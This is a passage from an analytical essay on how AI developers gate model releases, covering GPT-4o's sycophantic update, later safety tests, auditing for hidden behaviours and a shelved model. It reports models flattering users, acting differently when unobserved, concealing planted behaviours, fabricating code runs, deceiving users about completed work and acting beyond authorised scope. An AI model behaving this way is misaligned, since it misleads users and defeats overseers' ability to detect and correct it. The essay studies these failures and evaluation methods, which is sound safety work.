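The A/B test was not independent of the training either. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test, so a good result partly showed that the model had learned to earn them. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings and that this model proved too easy to exploit. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click the rating buttons.

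Sources disagree about whether OpenAI was chasing engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Lambert, who calls the episode an error and rejects talk of malice, wrote that for the people who train models' behaviour at AI companies, user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Both may be right, since different people train a model and manage the product. Even if nobody intended to make ChatGPT flattering to keep people using it, OpenAI counted HH's higher rate of daily return in its favour when choosing what to release.

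### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and feedback.

Users quickly complained about the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law collected more worrying examples. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These are users' reports of single conversations, so they can't show how common such answers were. But OpenAI confirmed the pattern, writing that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged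 impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the earlier instructions, which told the model to "match the user's vibe". On Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback, which it carried out over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

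In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that "we fell short" and put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Its later account described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, released in late March and called GG inside the company, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Neither account covers what the testers thought of GG, but if they raised no objection, they missed a milder form of the problem.

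The restored version also makes it harder to tell how much harm the April update did. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one filed in August by the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before HH came out, so HH cannot explain how those conversations began. The lawsuits' claims that ChatGPT caused these deaths are allegations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account of the launch decision comes from employees, not court documents.

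### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise was to formally treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. Where it could not measure these problems well, it committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have stopped its launch. OpenAI did not specify how many testers would have to object or who would decide whether an objection was serious enough.

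The company also promised to:

- give spot checks more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

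The most obvious gap was the lack of a sycophancy test. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on one when HH came out. OpenAI seems to have lacked a test before April 2025 more because it gave the work low priority than because the work was difficult.

### The tests that followed

OpenAI first published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with GPT-5 in August. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers less often than GPT-4o did, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users.

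OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to score well without becoming less sycophantic. The A/B figures are better evidence because they come from real conversations, although OpenAI called them preliminary.

GPT-5 launched in August without a test for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI said such problems were hard to measure partly because they seemed rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released in October, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The August model, tested retrospectively, gave acceptable answers in 50.7 per cent of the emotional reliance cases and 27.3 per cent of the mental health cases. OpenAI had built the tests around conversations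 that its models handled badly, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show how much a launch review could miss without such tests.

OpenAI added the tests to its pre-release review in November, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported results from a version of the tests in which simulated users respond to what the model writes. This method should help with long conversations, where OpenAI had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards needed strengthening. The table compares each new model with the one before it, and higher scores are better.

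| Release | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | 0.986 → 0.945 | 0.944 → 0.883 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 0.989 → 0.961 | 0.991 → 0.981 |

The rows aren't comparable because the tests changed. The August 2025 model, for example, scored 0.507 for emotional reliance in the October document and 0.688 in the November one.

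OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though both scores had fallen. In A/B tests, its mental health answers seemed slightly better than its predecessor's and its emotional reliance answers slightly worse, but OpenAI had low confidence in either difference and warned of wide error bars. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to measure a slight difference reliably.

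OpenAI faced a similar question when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on a self-harm test fell from 0.967 to 0.901, meaning the share of its messages that broke OpenAI's policies tripled from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy.

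This differs importantly from the HH decision because the online experiments looked for bad answers instead of counting approval. The offline test was also deliberately harsh. Still, in both cases OpenAI weighed a worse result on a relevant safety test against reassuring data from live users and released the model, and it published no score at which it would have stopped. OpenAI did not face this choice with GPT-6 Astra, released the following month, because its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

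These later tests all check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies. None measures flattery itself, and a model can praise a bad business plan without breaking a policy. Willison also complained that OpenAI had published "vanishingly little detail" about what the emotional reliance and mental health tests contain. The August 2026 document has no section on sycophancy.

*FIGS* (2026), a study by outside researchers, tested eight models directly for sycophancy, using 390 scenarios that invite it and 110 in which the user deserves support. GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 per cent of the 390. Across all eight models, 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures that graders cited came after the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed nearly all of them.

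Telling the models to put accuracy first cut Astra's failures to 3.1 per cent, but it then wrongly withheld support in 15.5 per cent of cases, up from 0.9 per cent. For Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. A gate that tested only for sycophancy would favour these colder versions, though OpenAI has found that coldness hurts its business. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

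## Whether a threshold can catch a harm nobody has defined

Sycophancy got past OpenAI's gate in April 2025 even though the company had a name for it and a written rule against it. A harm that nobody has defined is harder to stop, because testers don't know what an example of it would look like. A short argument leads to the conclusion that a threshold can catch such a harm only by luck:

1. A gate responds only to its metrics.
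2. A gate catches a harm only if at least one of its metrics moves with that harm.
3. Nobody chose any of the metrics to move with a harm that nobody had defined.
4. So if the gate catches such a harm, it does so by accident.

### Testing the premises

The argument that a gate responds only to its metrics holds if the decision consists only of comparing numbers with thresholds. But in OpenAI's procedure, a member of the Safety Advisory Group could also notice a problem that no score reflects.

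A gate detects a harm if it blocks harmful models at a higher rate than harmless ones, which requires a metric that is statistically related to the harm. The relationship need not be causal. A test of hacking skill might also flag manipulative models, because more capable models tend to be better at both hacking and manipulation. A gate can stop some harmful models without such a metric, but this isn't detection. If a company blocked one model in twenty by lottery, it would stop about one harmful model in twenty, but it would block harmless models just as often.

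The weak point of the argument is that a metric chosen with one harm in mind may also track others that nobody considered. The claim that nobody chose a metric to track the harm is strictly true only for unforeseen harms, since a company can deliberately pick a rough proxy for a harm it has named.

A threshold might often catch an undefined harm by accident, but nobody has grounds to rely on it. To find out how well a metric tracks a harm, a company has to measure both across a number of models, and it can't measure a harm it hasn't defined.

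### How much a weak relationship catches

In a simplified example, a company has 10,000 candidate models. Their scores on the gate's metric follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and so does the amount of harm they would do. The gate blocks the 500 models with the highest scores, and the company hopes these are the 500 most harmful ones. How many of the most harmful models the gate catches depends on the correlation between the metric and the harm.

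| Correlation | Most harmful models caught, out of 500 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 247 | about 49% |
| 0.5 | about 122 | about 24% |
| 0.2 | about 52 | about 10% |
| 0 | 25 | 5% |
| −0.2 | about 9 | about 2% |

With no correlation, the gate blocks 5 per cent of harmful models, the same share as it blocks of all models. A correlation of 0.2 doubles the share of harmful models blocked, but about 448 of the 500 worst models still pass. The company could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but to stop half at that correlation, it would have to block about a third of all its models.

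If a gate's metric is negatively correlated with safety, the models that pass are slightly more likely to be harmful than the full set of models tested. OpenAI had such a metric, user approval, which rose when models flattered users.

Adding metrics helps only if they are related to the harm. Unrelated tests block more models, but they block harmless ones as often as harmful ones.

Real scores and harms rarely follow bell curves, and a company would normally set its threshold at a level it considers dangerous, whatever share of models that blocks. The example only shows how quickly protection falls as the relationship weakens. For a harm that nobody has defined, the company doesn't know which row of the table applies.

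### What ten thousand clean tests establish

A company might instead run a very large number of varied tests on one model and release it if none finds anything bad. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the rate of bad answers could still be. If a model gives a bad answer with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean tests, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

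For 10,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.03 per cent. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had asked one question a week, a rate of 0.03 per cent would have meant 150,000 bad answers every week. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the company would need three million clean tests.

Even this limit holds only if the grader, whether a person or a program, recognises every bad answer. If the grader recognises only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). A grader that spots one bad answer in five raises the limit from 0.03 to 0.15 per cent. If it spots none, because nobody has told it what to look for, the tests set no limit, and ten thousand clean results would be consistent with a model that does the harmful thing in every conversation.

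The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption by training five small models to misbehave only when the standing instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. One model endorsed users' faulty reasoning, and another failed to mention obvious dangers. Each had a control, a similar model trained to behave well in every case.

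The researchers then tried ten known techniques for getting a model to reveal hidden behaviour. They collected 100 answers from every model with each technique, and an AI grader checked the answers for the behaviour. Although the grader had been told what to look for, it found the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in the trained models and their controls. The models were artificial and had a deliberately narrow trigger, so the experiment doesn't establish how often real models hide behaviour this way. But a large set of tests gives little assurance about a situation that none of them contains.

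### General ability as a catch-all

A company may not need to define the harm if new harms tend to come with new abilities. It could set a threshold on general ability and treat every model beyond it as unexplored. The shared perplexity thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November 2026 come close to this. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because OpenAI has found this harder as its models have become more capable.

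Jakub Pachocki had made the technical case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict a very large body of data, it acquires abilities that are hard to foresee. Pachocki argues that perplexity tracks pretraining progress better than any list of tasks, because developers have to keep replacing their tasks as models master them. He reports the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's internal code. The middle column below converts his figures to perplexity, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual.

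| Log-perplexity | Equally likely continuations | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 could reason productively step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Under 2.2 | Models gained "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A model began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
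| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet reached; OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values. He doesn't know which abilities will appear in the next range either, and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

This is the most direct reply to the argument, because Pachocki proposes the metric partly to address unknown abilities. A company that reaches a perplexity threshold has a reason to stop and examine its model, even though the threshold doesn't show what is wrong with it. If developers agree to wait at the threshold until they can monitor their models properly, they may prevent harms that they never identify. For harms that grow with general ability, such as a new kind of cyberattack, such a threshold seems better than none.

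It does much less for harms that arise after pretraining, as GPT-4o's flattery probably did. Two versions of GPT-4o built on the same pretrained model would have the same base perplexity even if only one of them flattered users, so base perplexity can't be used to predict sycophancy among such versions.

Capabilities can also grow a great deal while perplexity hardly changes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi supports publishing the figures but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period through later stages of training, including training in step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold set just beyond GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress.

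Pachocki adds that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Text is inherently unpredictable to some degree, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero. He expects gains to shrink as models approach the lowest possible value, but each gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence. Evenly spaced thresholds would then allow a bigger jump in ability each time, and developers would have to guess how much closer together to set them.

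Comparing scores across laboratories is an easier problem. Perplexity is averaged per token, the short piece of text that a model handles as a unit, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same system of tokens. The model scored 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, put in the same range as the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, as thezvi reports. Suleyman suggested that other laboratories might have to measure per byte of text instead. A shared scale would not settle what a low score implies. Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

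There is no threshold to evaluate yet. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He would let developers pass the limit once they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. But the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI's follow-up eight days later names monitorability as the focus but doesn't supply these details, and Infocom notes that it also doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the limits.

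### Testers without a checklist

A company can use open-ended red teaming instead of a general metric. Testers explore the model without a list of harms to look for and report anything that worries them. This addresses the problem with graders, because an experienced person can recognise a kind of bad answer that nobody has written down. The testers who found that GPT-4o's April update felt off did something similar.

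But people are slow, and rare behaviour is hard to find by hand. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, testers who have 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with it have only a 39 per cent chance of seeing the harm at all. Skilled testers should do better because they look where they expect trouble, but their expectations may be a poor guide to an unforeseen harm.

Researchers have tested people's ability to find hidden problems in "auditing games", in which teams investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these games. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model was secretly pursuing high scores from its training process. In the other, seeing only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify which models were sandbagging. Two games are too few to give a success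 rate, but the results suggest that people can find some hidden problems, and that success depends heavily on the kind of problem and on their access to the model.

Developers' safety frameworks barely mention searching for unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On identifying previously unknown risks, nine companies scored 0, meaning their frameworks never mention it, and the other three scored at most 10, meaning they barely acknowledge it. Amazon and G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might turn up new risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve described a process for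 discovering new categories of risk.

OpenAI went further in the first version of its framework. It acknowledged that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to a "dedicated workstream" for finding new ones and adding them. By the time of the study, it had dropped that commitment, but it still had the highest score of the twelve on identifying risks in general, at only 32 per cent.

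These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it commits to. Stelling and colleagues ignored research papers and the safety documents that accompany individual models. Anthropic, for instance, published work on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit because the practice was missing from its framework. OpenAI's six reports of unexpected behaviour in September 2026 also show that it looks beyond its tracked categories. The researchers assigned scores using their own judgement, and their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. They checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could get credit for committing to a search that finds nothing.

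Still, if a company explores its models but has not committed to doing so, it can cut the exploration short before an urgent launch without breaking any rule.

### Automated searches for hidden behaviour

AI systems can do some of this exploration faster than people can. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well an AI investigator finds a behaviour when nobody has told it what to look for. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours show up constantly, such as flattering the user, while others appear only in particular contexts, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

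The researchers produced four versions of each behaviour, 56 models in all. To plant the behaviour, they trained a model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. Then they used one of two methods to train the model not to confess when asked. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another AI system checked whether any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

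| Investigator's tools or target models | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus the best tool | 58.0% |
| Conversation plus the worst tool | 22.3% |
| Easiest group of models, average over all tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group of models, average over all tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. The worst tool let the investigator adjust the target's internal workings in a way that should have made it more honest. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false admissions.

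The hardest models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and then gone through the stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer can't know in advance whether its model resembles the easy group or the hard one.

Success also varied widely between behaviours. In one, the model withholds information when the user might harm animals. With conversation alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified a form of sycophancy, in which the model agrees with users even when they are wrong, in only 17 of 64. When the researchers added reports from Petri, a tool that generates test conversations automatically, the sycophancy figure rose to 41 but the animal welfare figure fell to 37. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and the investigator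 spent much of its time on ideas taken from them, so even a search with no fixed target depends on what its designers imagined.

These detection rates are encouraging, since thresholds can catch an undefined harm only by luck. The investigator was a small model, yet it often found behaviours that nobody had described to it. The researchers think better tools and prompting would improve its results.

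However, the experiment was easier than a real audit. The investigator knew that each model had something to find. The researchers also knew the answer, so they could credit a run for one right guess among ten, whereas in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten. If each successful run contains one right guess, a company would have to check about 28 guesses for every planted behaviour it found with conversation alone, or about 17 with the best tool. Some of the other guesses might describe real faults that Llama already had. But because every model had a planted behaviour, the experiment didn't measure how often false alarms occur on models without one.

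The experiment is also limited because the researchers had to think of all 14 behaviours before planting them, so someone already knew what the investigator was trying to find. No experiment can measure the detection rate for harms that nobody has thought of, because there would be no answer to check the guesses against.

Real models have hidden faults that automated searches can find. Kane and colleagues recount that Transluce, an AI research group, ran a large search for prompts that make publicly available models behave unexpectedly. It found prompts that led one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to claim that it had run code when it had not. Kane and colleagues' own test prompts showed no sign of this. A user who relies on such a claim might put untested software into service.

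Searches of this kind may become less effective. Pachocki expects the main ways of auditing models' behaviour to get worse as perplexity falls. He also expects models to become more aware that they are being tested or trained, and a model that recognises it is being audited can behave well until the audit ends.

### From a discovery to a criterion

All these searches produce candidates, and someone has to decide which are harms. The investigator in *AuditBench* could report that a model withholds information from people who might hurt animals, but not whether that is a defect. Some people would want a model to do this, while a pest controller might find such a model useless. People could also disagree about a model that flatters its users in what the researchers call a "sensible and appropriate way".

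Describing a candidate correctly can also be difficult. One planted behaviour was a tendency to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri reports described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. In a real company, that mistake could lead staff to build a test for the wrong problem, and the model might then pass that test.

Standard risk management separates these tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Red teaming and automated searches belong mainly to identification. In analysis, people estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and in evaluation they compare it with criteria set during planning to decide whether it is acceptable. A harm discovered during identification may have no criterion because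 the planners didn't know about it, and they would have to go back and write one.

Suppose OpenAI wanted its gate to cover the fabricated code runs that Transluce found. Before a threshold could catch this fault in the next model, OpenAI's staff would have to define what counts as a fabrication, including unclear cases such as a model that predicts a program's output without labeling it as a prediction. They would also need a set of tasks that represents how people use the model, a grader that can tell whether the code really ran, an estimate of the damage a false claim does, and a rate above which the company would hold back the release.

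Once people have defined a behaviour, they can check for it more sensitively than a search can. The main contribution of Kane and colleagues is a method of this kind. They collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and train the model on them, but let the training change only a small fraction of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the tendency picks it up more readily than one that doesn't. They measure this with a ratio:

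R = (behaviour score after training a fraction of the parameters) ÷ (behaviour score after training all of them)

With 5 per cent of the parameters, R was 0.64 for Qwen's fabricated code runs. It was 0.00 for lashing out at the user and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that Transluce's search had not found in Qwen. The method revealed the tendency to fabricate code runs without using any of the prompts that trigger it.

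The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. One of the *AuditBench* models was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the researchers tested it with examples that dismissed internal safety checks and urged the rapid release of powerful AI. The model learned these more readily than the untrained original did. A company might therefore catch a harm that closely resembles one it has defined, although nobody knows how close the resemblance has to be. The researchers have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, so a company couldn't yet set a sound blocking threshold on R. The method also doesn't help with a behaviour nobody suspects, because nobody would collect the examples.

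Companies' written policies contain little about how a discovery should become a criterion. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies committed to using red-teaming results in its models of how harm could occur, and all scored 10 per cent or below for this. A tester at one of these companies could find and properly report a serious new problem and still have no assurance from the framework that anyone would build a test for it before the next release.

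A search may also turn up a new behaviour a week before launch, too late to build and validate a test for it. The company can't have set a threshold for that behaviour in advance, and one chosen that week would be subject to the pressures that setting thresholds in advance is meant to avoid. Someone then has to decide without a measurement whether to release the model.

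## Stopping a release on judgement

When a model passes every test but someone still thinks it is unsafe, stopping the release means overriding the gate. A developer can allow for this in three ways. It can give an expert a veto over the release. It can adopt a precautionary rule and treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it can't rule that out. Or it can require a safety case, which makes the developer responsible for arguing that the model is safe enough, so critics don't have to show that it is dangerous.

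Only a veto can stop a release on suspicion alone, because a precautionary rule needs a threshold that somebody has already defined, and a safety case needs a list of the ways the model could do harm. OpenAI's 2025 promise to heed qualitative signals comes closest to a veto.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence against letting experts overrule formulas. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert uses judgement to weigh the information, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. The predictions concerned such things as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In the about 20 comparative studies Meehl found, the experts hardly ever did better than the formula.

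*Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. The formulas had the advantage regardless of the experts' experience. Experts did relatively worse when the information included interviews, which is a reason to be wary of vibe checks, because a tester chatting with a model is doing something like an interview.

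One likely reason is that a formula weighs each piece of information the same way every time, while a person may give more weight to whatever was vivid or came last. Many experts also never find out how their predictions turned out, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

But in these studies the formula and the expert were trying to predict the same outcome, whereas none of the scores that OpenAI collected on HH, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, was meant to predict sycophancy. The research can't be dismissed just because nobody had fitted those scores to data on harm. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a formula with crude, equal weights can beat experts. But its inputs must point in the right direction, and user approval pointed in the wrong one. The research is therefore a strong argument against a tester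 who wants to overrule a well-validated cybersecurity test on a hunch, but a much weaker one against a tester who is worried about a harm that no score covers.

Accuracy may also be the wrong standard for a veto, which can only stop releases, because releasing a harmful model and holding up a harmless one are not equally bad. Suppose 100 models pass a gate and five of them are harmful. Testers with a veto stop three of those five, but they also stop ten of the 95 harmless models. The veto lowers the number of correct decisions from 95 to 88, but it also lowers the number of harmful releases from five to two. It is worth having if releasing a harmful model is more than about 3.3 times as bad as holding up a harmless one.

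### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes depart from a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs because they rarely appear in the data behind it.

Experts see too many cases as exceptions to a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to adjust a formula's conclusions make more wrong changes than right ones.

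A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because anyone can check that the leg is broken, and a man with a broken leg almost certainly won't go out. A tester who says that a model "feels off" offers no fact to check and no clear link to harm, so the remark resembles the clinical impressions that did badly in the studies. The complaint that HH praised users in over-the-top language was more like a broken leg, because others could have checked it against the transcripts and such flattery went against the Model Spec.

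Vague unease is therefore a reason to hold a release for a few days and check whether the unease is justified. In HH's case, OpenAI could have shown readers unlabelled answers from the old and new models to 200 prompts and asked which answer in each pair was more flattering. If the models were equally flattering, readers would pick the new one between about 86 and 114 times in 95 per cent of such trials, so a count of 130 would have been evidence that the new model was more flattering.

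According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to a model trained for long-running tasks in 2026 after limited internal use revealed failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. It then built new tests from those failures, started monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This is probably the clearest documented case of OpenAI stopping a model for something its tests had missed. However, the people who stopped it had seen actual failures, so the case supports acting on specific evidence that the tests missed more than it supports acting on a feeling.

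### The "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI applied its precautionary rule to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT released in July 2025 that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High. It treated the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level, including monitors that check conversations for dangerous biology. A month later, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High for the same reason. Coulton (2025) reported for Bloomberg Government that by December OpenAI was assuming new models could pose a High risk.

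The rule changed the conditions of ChatGPT agent's public release but did not prevent it. This makes the rule a milder override than a veto, and one that a company can use more often.

It had a bigger effect on Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pause applied to internal work because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On 1 September, before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. If that finding is right, the precaution gave OpenAI more than three weeks of tighter security that it would not have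 had if it had waited for proof.

With ChatGPT agent, it is much harder to tell whether the precaution was necessary. If nobody used it to build a weapon, that could be because the model couldn't have helped or because the safeguards worked.

Taken literally, the rule would apply to every model, since no number of tests can prove that an ability is absent. A company has to decide how much doubt is enough. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, D the cost of putting extra safeguards on a harmless model, and M the cost of releasing a dangerous one without them. If the safeguards work, precaution has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, and going without has an expected cost of p × M. Precaution is cheaper when

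p > D ÷ (D + M)

If a miss would do 19 times as much harm as needless safeguards, the company should act once the probability exceeds 5 per cent, and if it would do 999 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent. OpenAI has not published a probability or a ratio of harms for any of these decisions, so outsiders can't check whether it applies the rule consistently.

It is also unclear how far the rule binds OpenAI, because its Frontier Governance Framework describes only past decisions, made "out of an abundance of caution", and makes no commitment about future ones. The rule could not have stopped HH, because OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy.

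### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, whose report thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

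Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", in which a model stops before it has finished the job. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. Training a model not to give up may also teach it not to stop where it should, although OpenAI has not published a diagnosis. OpenAI planned to look for the root cause and train the same base model further, with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

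Measurement clearly played a part in the decision, whether the model failed a test or somebody judged it unsafe. OpenAI had tests for both problems, since its system card for GPT-6 Astra reported how well that model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users, for example about its coding work or when its search tool was broken. Jain's comparison with the earlier model presumably rests on tests like these.

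None of the published accounts gives a score for GPT-6.1 Astra or a pass mark that it missed. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain spoke of "a trade-off" and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". That sounds like a human judgement rather than a missed numerical threshold. thezvi recounts that Sam Altman said on television that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

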